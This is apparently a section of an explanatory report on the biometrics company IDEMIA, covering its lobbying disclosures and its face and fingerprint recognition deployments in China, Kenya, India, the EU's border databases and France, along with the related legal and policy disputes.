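IDEMIA's US company, IDEMIA Identity & Security USA, reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025 (IDEMIA, 2026). Two of its in-house lobbyists, Lisa Shoemaker and George Stephen Williams Jr., contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, the TSA, the border agency and the departments of Homeland Security and State. Their subjects included "issues related to facial recognition", "issues related to Artificial Intelligence", border security, visa waiting times and TSA PreCheck.

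The filing names three bills, none of which is mainly about face recognition:

- H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law
- S. 2296, a version of the annual defence authorisation bill
- S. 1582, the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, a type of digital currency

The filing also lists funding for the Department of Homeland Security and the reauthorisation of the TSA. H.R. 1 and the GENIUS Act had become law in July 2025, before the quarter began. IDEMIA may have been interested in how agencies would spend the money from H.R. 1. The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to check their customers' identities, which could create business for an identity company. The filing does not give IDEMIA's reason for listing either law, or show whether the company supported or opposed any restriction on face recognition.

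IDEMIA also hires outside firms. BGR Government Affairs (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported $50,000 in fees from the company for the second quarter of 2026. The firm lobbied on aviation security, access control at military bases, identity verification, enrolment and "contactless capture" of biometrics. Its lobbyist, William Crozer, a former special assistant to the president, contacted ten parts of the executive branch, including the TSA, the border agency, the Postal Service and the White House budget office, but not Congress. These contacts look more like an effort to win or keep government business than a campaign over a bill.

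Adding BGR's fee to IDEMIA's $230,000 would not give a meaningful total. The two figures cover different quarters, and companies with their own lobbyists normally include payments to outside firms in the spending they report.

Two smaller lobbying engagements also concerned IDEMIA's products. In one, which has since ended, the Mabus Group lobbied the Senate for a subsidiary, IDEMIA National Security Solutions, on biometric and access control technology for military bases. All three of its lobbyists had worked for members of Congress, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Mabus Group behalf of National Security Solutions Idemia*. In the other, Crozer registered in Virginia in May 2023 to support IDEMIA's dealings with state agencies on biometrics and identity verification. *IDEMIA*, a page by VPAP, a Virginia group that tracks money in politics, lists the cost as $2,000.

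Neither IDEMIA's filing nor BGR's mentions the EU AI Act. Nothing in either filing suggests that IDEMIA asked American officials to raise the Act with Brussels, although the company could have reported such a request under "issues related to Artificial Intelligence".

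## The record of deployed systems in China, Kenya, India, the EU's borders and France

A government that buys a biometric system decides whose faces and fingerprints go into the database and what officials do with a match. But the supplier chooses its customers and can often foresee how they will use the product, and critics of IDEMIA's business in China and Kenya have relied mainly on this point.

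### Face recognition for the Shanghai police

Morpho sold face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police in 2015, two years before it became part of IDEMIA. Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) cites a procurement notice of 24 March 2015 that names the Shanghai Public Security Bureau as the buyer and Morpho's local subsidiary as the winning bidder.

IDEMIA confirmed the 2015 sale when Amnesty asked about it. It said the product identified faces in recorded footage, not live video, and helped detectives investigate burglaries and other crimes. It also said its policy since the 2017 merger had been not to sell identification systems to Chinese authorities, both to protect its technology and because it was concerned about what the authorities might do with it. Amnesty welcomed the policy, but said IDEMIA had provided no evidence that anyone assessed the human rights risks before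 the sale.

A procurement notice and the company's own confirmation leave no real doubt that the sale took place. How the police used the software is unknown. Amnesty linked cameras made by Axis, a Swedish company, to Skynet and Sharp Eyes, two huge Chinese surveillance networks, but it did not show that Morpho's software was connected to either.

IDEMIA's answer relies on the distinction between live and post identification that the AI Act later adopted. But the Act often requires a judge's approval for searches of recorded images, and Amnesty found no such requirement in the policy document that launched Sharp Eyes, so the distinction is less reassuring in Shanghai than it would be in Lyon. Amnesty urged companies not to sell either kind of system to police.

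Amnesty also argued that the case exposed a gap in the law, because neither EU nor national export controls covered the sale. The EU was then revising its controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Amnesty wanted the new rules to cover surveillance technology in general terms, so that they would not go out of date, and to make exporters assess human rights risks. The Council was resisting such safeguards.

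The EU closed part of the gap in 2021. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, exporters must now notify the authorities if they know that a buyer intends to use a surveillance product for repression or serious human rights violations, even if the product is not on the EU's control list. The authorities can then block the export. But the rule applies only to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The Commission suggested in guidelines published in October 2024 that face recognition for stored video could qualify. SIPRI finds this hard to reconcile with the definition, because much of the footage comes from street cameras that everyone can see.

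A sale like the one in 2015 might therefore still go ahead without a licence. The export ban Parliament proposed for the AI Act might not have stopped such a sale either, because it applied only to banned systems and Parliament did not want to ban all police searches of recordings.

### Kenya's elections

IDEMIA's predecessor Morpho first supplied voter registration kits to Kenya in 2013. For the August 2017 general election, the company, by then called OT-Morpho, supplied 45,000 biometric kits under a contract reportedly worth 4.2 billion shillings ($42 million), according to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA defends value of biometric voter kits to Kenyan committee*. Polling staff used the kits to check voters' identities and send in results.

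Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential result in September 2017 and ordered a new vote within 60 days, which the electoral commission set for 17 October. Africanews' *Kenya's election re-run may delay, IT firm says machines won't be ready* (2017) reported that OT-Morpho had written to the commission on 18 September, saying it would have to reinstall both its electronic systems and could not finish by then. The vote took place on 26 October, and the company received a further 2.5 billion shillings ($25 million).

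Some politicians accused IDEMIA of helping to rig the election. The Supreme Court's annulment of the election does not prove this, since the court mainly criticized the electoral commission for not sending and verifying the results as the law required. IDEMIA's executives later defended the technology's performance before the Public Accounts Committee of Kenya's parliament.

On 24 April 2019 Kenya's National Assembly voted to bar IDEMIA from doing business in the country for at least ten years. Members of parliament said the company had broken the Companies Act and received irregular payments, according to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan MPs vote to block French firm Idemia from the country* (2019). A parliamentary committee also wanted the electoral commission to recover money it had paid under the contracts.

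The High Court overturned all of this a year later. Justice John Mativo ruled that the committee could recommend an investigation, but only a court could cancel a contract or impose a penalty. The Star's *PAC faulted in IEBC dispute with French firm* (2020) reported that he also called it irrational to judge the contracts by provisions that were not in force when the parties signed them. IDEMIA won on these two grounds, and the judgment didn't establish that every payment was proper or that the kits were good value.

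The commission's chairman then announced that it would keep using IDEMIA's kits for the 2022 election, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in Africa this week*. But the commission eventually gave the contract for that election to Smartmatic, a competitor.

### Kenya's digital identity system

Under a 2018 contract, IDEMIA also supplied equipment for Huduma Namba, a digital identity system that would give each resident a single number for access to public services. The company delivered more than 30,000 kits for recording people's details and biometrics, and the government had registered over 15 million people when the ministry issued a statement in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *IDEMIA ban by Kenyan National Assembly appealed*, the ministry said that IDEMIA's contract was already complete and that the core software was Kenyan, so the parliamentary vote against the company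 would not affect the programme.

The most serious objection to Huduma Namba was that it could exclude people who already struggled to get identity documents. Kenya's Nubians, descended from soldiers the British brought from Sudan, had long faced extra checks when they applied for identity cards. Anyone without the documents to register for the new system risked losing access to schools, hospitals and other services. More accurate fingerprint readers would not help people who lacked the documents to register.

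Kenyan courts twice ruled against the government. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the system to continue only if the government first put an adequate legal framework in place. In the second judgment, published by Kenya Law (2021), the court found that the government should have assessed the risks to personal data before it launched the identity card that went with the number.

Campaigners then used France's 2017 duty of vigilance law against the supplier, IDEMIA. The law requires large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing human rights abuses and environmental damage linked to their business. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and the French group Data Rights sent IDEMIA formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022, and went to court in Paris in July 2022. According to the Kenya Human Rights Commission, they alleged that IDEMIA had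 not properly examined the human rights risks of its Kenyan contract.

The parties settled the case through mediation, without a judgment. Clifford Chance (2025), an international law firm, dates the settlement to 2023 and counts it as one of only two such settlements under the law by March 2025. In the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements*, the campaigners say IDEMIA expanded the digital identity part of its plan and adopted several of their suggestions. It did not agree to their key provisions on exclusion. Damaris Onyancha, the commission's legal officer, called the result "still far from what we hoped for".

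No court has found that IDEMIA broke the vigilance law, and the settlement in Paris improved the company's plan without providing a remedy to anyone in Kenya. The settlement changed what IDEMIA promises to do before its next contract, which none of the Kenyan cases had done because they dealt with decisions by parliament, the electoral commission and the government.

### Removing duplicates from Aadhaar

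Aadhaar, India's national identity number, is by far the largest programme IDEMIA and its predecessors have worked on. According to IDEMIA (2021), it covers 1.2 billion people and records their fingerprints, faces and irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) began enrolling people in 2010 and needed a way to stop anyone from getting two numbers.

The method is called de-duplication. When someone applies, the system searches the records of everyone already enrolled, and if it finds a likely match, the application goes no further until someone has checked it. In principle a register of N people requires about N²/2 comparisons between pairs of people. For 1.2 billion people, that is about 720 quadrillion, so speed matters almost as much as accuracy. Small error rates also affect many people. If the system wrongly flagged one new applicant in a thousand, 1.2 million people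 would have trouble getting a number. (The error rate is invented.)

UIDAI initially divided this work between three suppliers: Accenture, the Indian company Mahindra Satyam, and L-1 Identity Solutions. Morpho provided the biometric technology that Mahindra Satyam integrated with the other systems, according to Security World Market's *India initiates 1.2 billion resident biometric enrolment programme*. Safran, Morpho's owner, bought L-1 the following year, so companies that later became part of IDEMIA were involved in two of the three bids.

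Rediff (2010) reported that suppliers would receive only 2.75 rupees for each person they checked, when an official had expected about 9 rupees. Three suppliers would split the work 5:3:2, with Accenture getting the largest share. The first contract covered up to 200 million people. If UIDAI paid one supplier for each person, the total would be 550 million rupees, or about $12 million. The two groups that used Morpho and L-1 would have shared half of that.

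Much of the criticism of Aadhaar concerns a different step, verification. Many Indians have to prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint, when they collect subsidised food. The check can fail because a labourer's fingerprints have worn down or because the shop has no internet connection, so a family can lose its rations even if the de-duplication worked perfectly. The government decided to make food depend on the check, and local officials decide whether to help people who fail it. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it.

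Suppliers are responsible for how well their technology works. India's state auditor, CAG of India (2021), criticised UIDAI for not collecting the damages owed for poor performance by biometric systems. UIDAI has since changed its technology. In 2021 it chose Neurotechnology and Tata Consultancy Services as one of three new supplier teams, and in *The Invisible Shield* (2026) it announced a new AI platform for finding duplicates. Morpho's work in 2010 therefore shows that its technology could operate on a national scale, but is poor evidence about Aadhaar's accuracy today.

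### The EU's border databases

IDEMIA's most important European contract is for the Shared Biometric Matching System. In 2020 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, awarded the framework contract, worth about €300 million, to IDEMIA and the French IT company Sopra Steria. The contract was to last four years, and the system was to hold fingerprints and faces from over 400 million non-EU citizens by 2022, according to Biometric Update's *EU border biometrics contract for Entry/Exit System awarded*.

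Before this, each EU database had its own way of searching biometrics. The new system stores templates from several databases in one place, so an official can submit a fingerprint or a face once and search all those they are authorised to access. A border guard might find that a traveller who gives one name at the airport applied for a visa under another.

The matching system began operating in May 2025, according to eu-LISA. It first served the database of visa applicants and the Entry/Exit System, which records short-stay visitors' border crossings and replaces passport stamps. IDEMIA (2025) announced the launch that August and said it had led the design and implementation with Sopra Steria. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reported that the EU introduced a new version of Eurodac, its asylum database, in June 2026. Eurodac now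 holds facial images as well as fingerprints and is linked to the matching system, so IDEMIA's technology now helps to identify asylum seekers too.

The Entry/Exit System has had a difficult first year. In April 2026 the Commission declared it fully operational and put the average time to register a traveller at 70 seconds. By then the system had recorded 52 million entries and exits and more than 27,000 refusals of entry, almost 700 of them for people considered security threats, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. These figures don't measure the system's accuracy, because border guards also refuse people who lack the right documents or have overstayed on earlier visits.

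Over the summer, border posts could still suspend biometric checks when queues grew too long. This flexibility ended on 6 September. The next day Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, reported queues of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris, and said that processing a passenger now took 90 seconds instead of 20. Suppose 180 passengers arrive at six staffed desks. At 20 seconds each, the last one gets through after 10 minutes. At 90 seconds each, it takes 45 minutes, and by then more flights may have landed. (The numbers of passengers and desks are invented.)

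Biometric checks on ferry passengers at Dover under the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) had not begun, according to Rowland (2026), in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*. EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System* reported that the Commission refused a suspension. The Commission argued that only about 20 of some 1,500 border posts were in difficulty and that suspending the system would make it harder to calculate how long visitors could stay. Twenty posts could affect many travellers if they include large airports. In early December the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable", according to Cudahy (2026), in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*.

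The queues are weak evidence against IDEMIA's technology. Most visitors have to give four fingerprints and be photographed when they first register, and the time this takes depends on staff, kiosks and national software as well as the central search. The complaints are also awkward for IDEMIA. The airline association IATA was among the groups pressing the Commission over the queues in September, and in October IATA and IDEMIA joined the same coalition on travel biometrics.

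#### More time to comply with the AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that identify people at the border as high-risk, even if the travellers are standing in front of the camera. But under Article 111, AI components of the EU's own large databases that are put into service before 2 August 2027 do not have to comply until the end of 2030. The matching system could therefore operate for more than five years before it has to meet the Act's requirements. Data protection law and the databases' own rules apply in the meantime.

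This delay helps IDEMIA and Sopra Steria, but industry does not seem to have won it during the negotiations. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, was more generous, exempting existing systems indefinitely unless their design or purpose changed significantly. The EU institutions also had an obvious interest in not having to rebuild databases that were already late.

#### Meetings with the border agencies

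Companies that sell border technology have had good access to the agencies that buy it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, reported in 2021 that Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, had met 108 companies but only one non-governmental organisation between 2017 and 2019. eu-LISA also holds regular round tables with industry.

Such meetings give companies a chance to shape what an agency thinks is possible before it writes a tender. They also let the agency learn what is on the market, which it needs to know. A count of meetings is a poor measure of IDEMIA's access to eu-LISA because, as a contractor, the company has to discuss the matching system with the agency's staff regularly, outside lobbying meetings.

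### The French debate

France has been more cautious about live face recognition at home than its position in the AI Act negotiations might suggest. In May 2022 three senators, Marc-Philippe Daubresse, Arnaud de Belenet and Jérôme Durain, published a report with 30 proposals on biometric recognition in public places. They wanted to ban live identification in general but allow narrow exceptions for the security services under a three-year experimental law. The Senate passed a bill along these lines on 12 June 2023, two days before the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions. The bill then stalled in the National Assembly.

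For the 2024 Paris Olympics, the government chose algorithmic video surveillance, in which software looks for events instead of identifying people. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed trials of the technology but prohibited face recognition and any other use of biometric data in them. The government listed eight kinds of event for the software to detect, including fires, abandoned objects, dangerous crowding and people entering closed areas. Police could still compare a suspect's image with photographs in their criminal records database, as they could before the law.

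Opponents such as La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argued that the trials would get the public used to automated surveillance and make face recognition easier to introduce later. The worry is plausible because the same cameras could supply images to both event detection and face recognition software. But event detection doesn't need a watchlist or a template of anyone's face, so moving to face recognition would require a new law as well as new software.

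The interior ministry selected four French companies other than IDEMIA to supply the trial systems: Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision. An official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software worked fairly well for detecting people in closed areas but poorly for detecting abandoned objects. The evaluation did not cover IDEMIA's products.

The trials were due to end in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend them in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then sought to extend them until the end of 2027 through its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The Senate approved that bill in June 2025 and kept the ban on face recognition. IDEMIA also sells video analysis software, so it could benefit if France made algorithmic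 surveillance permanent, but that would not open the French market for live face recognition.
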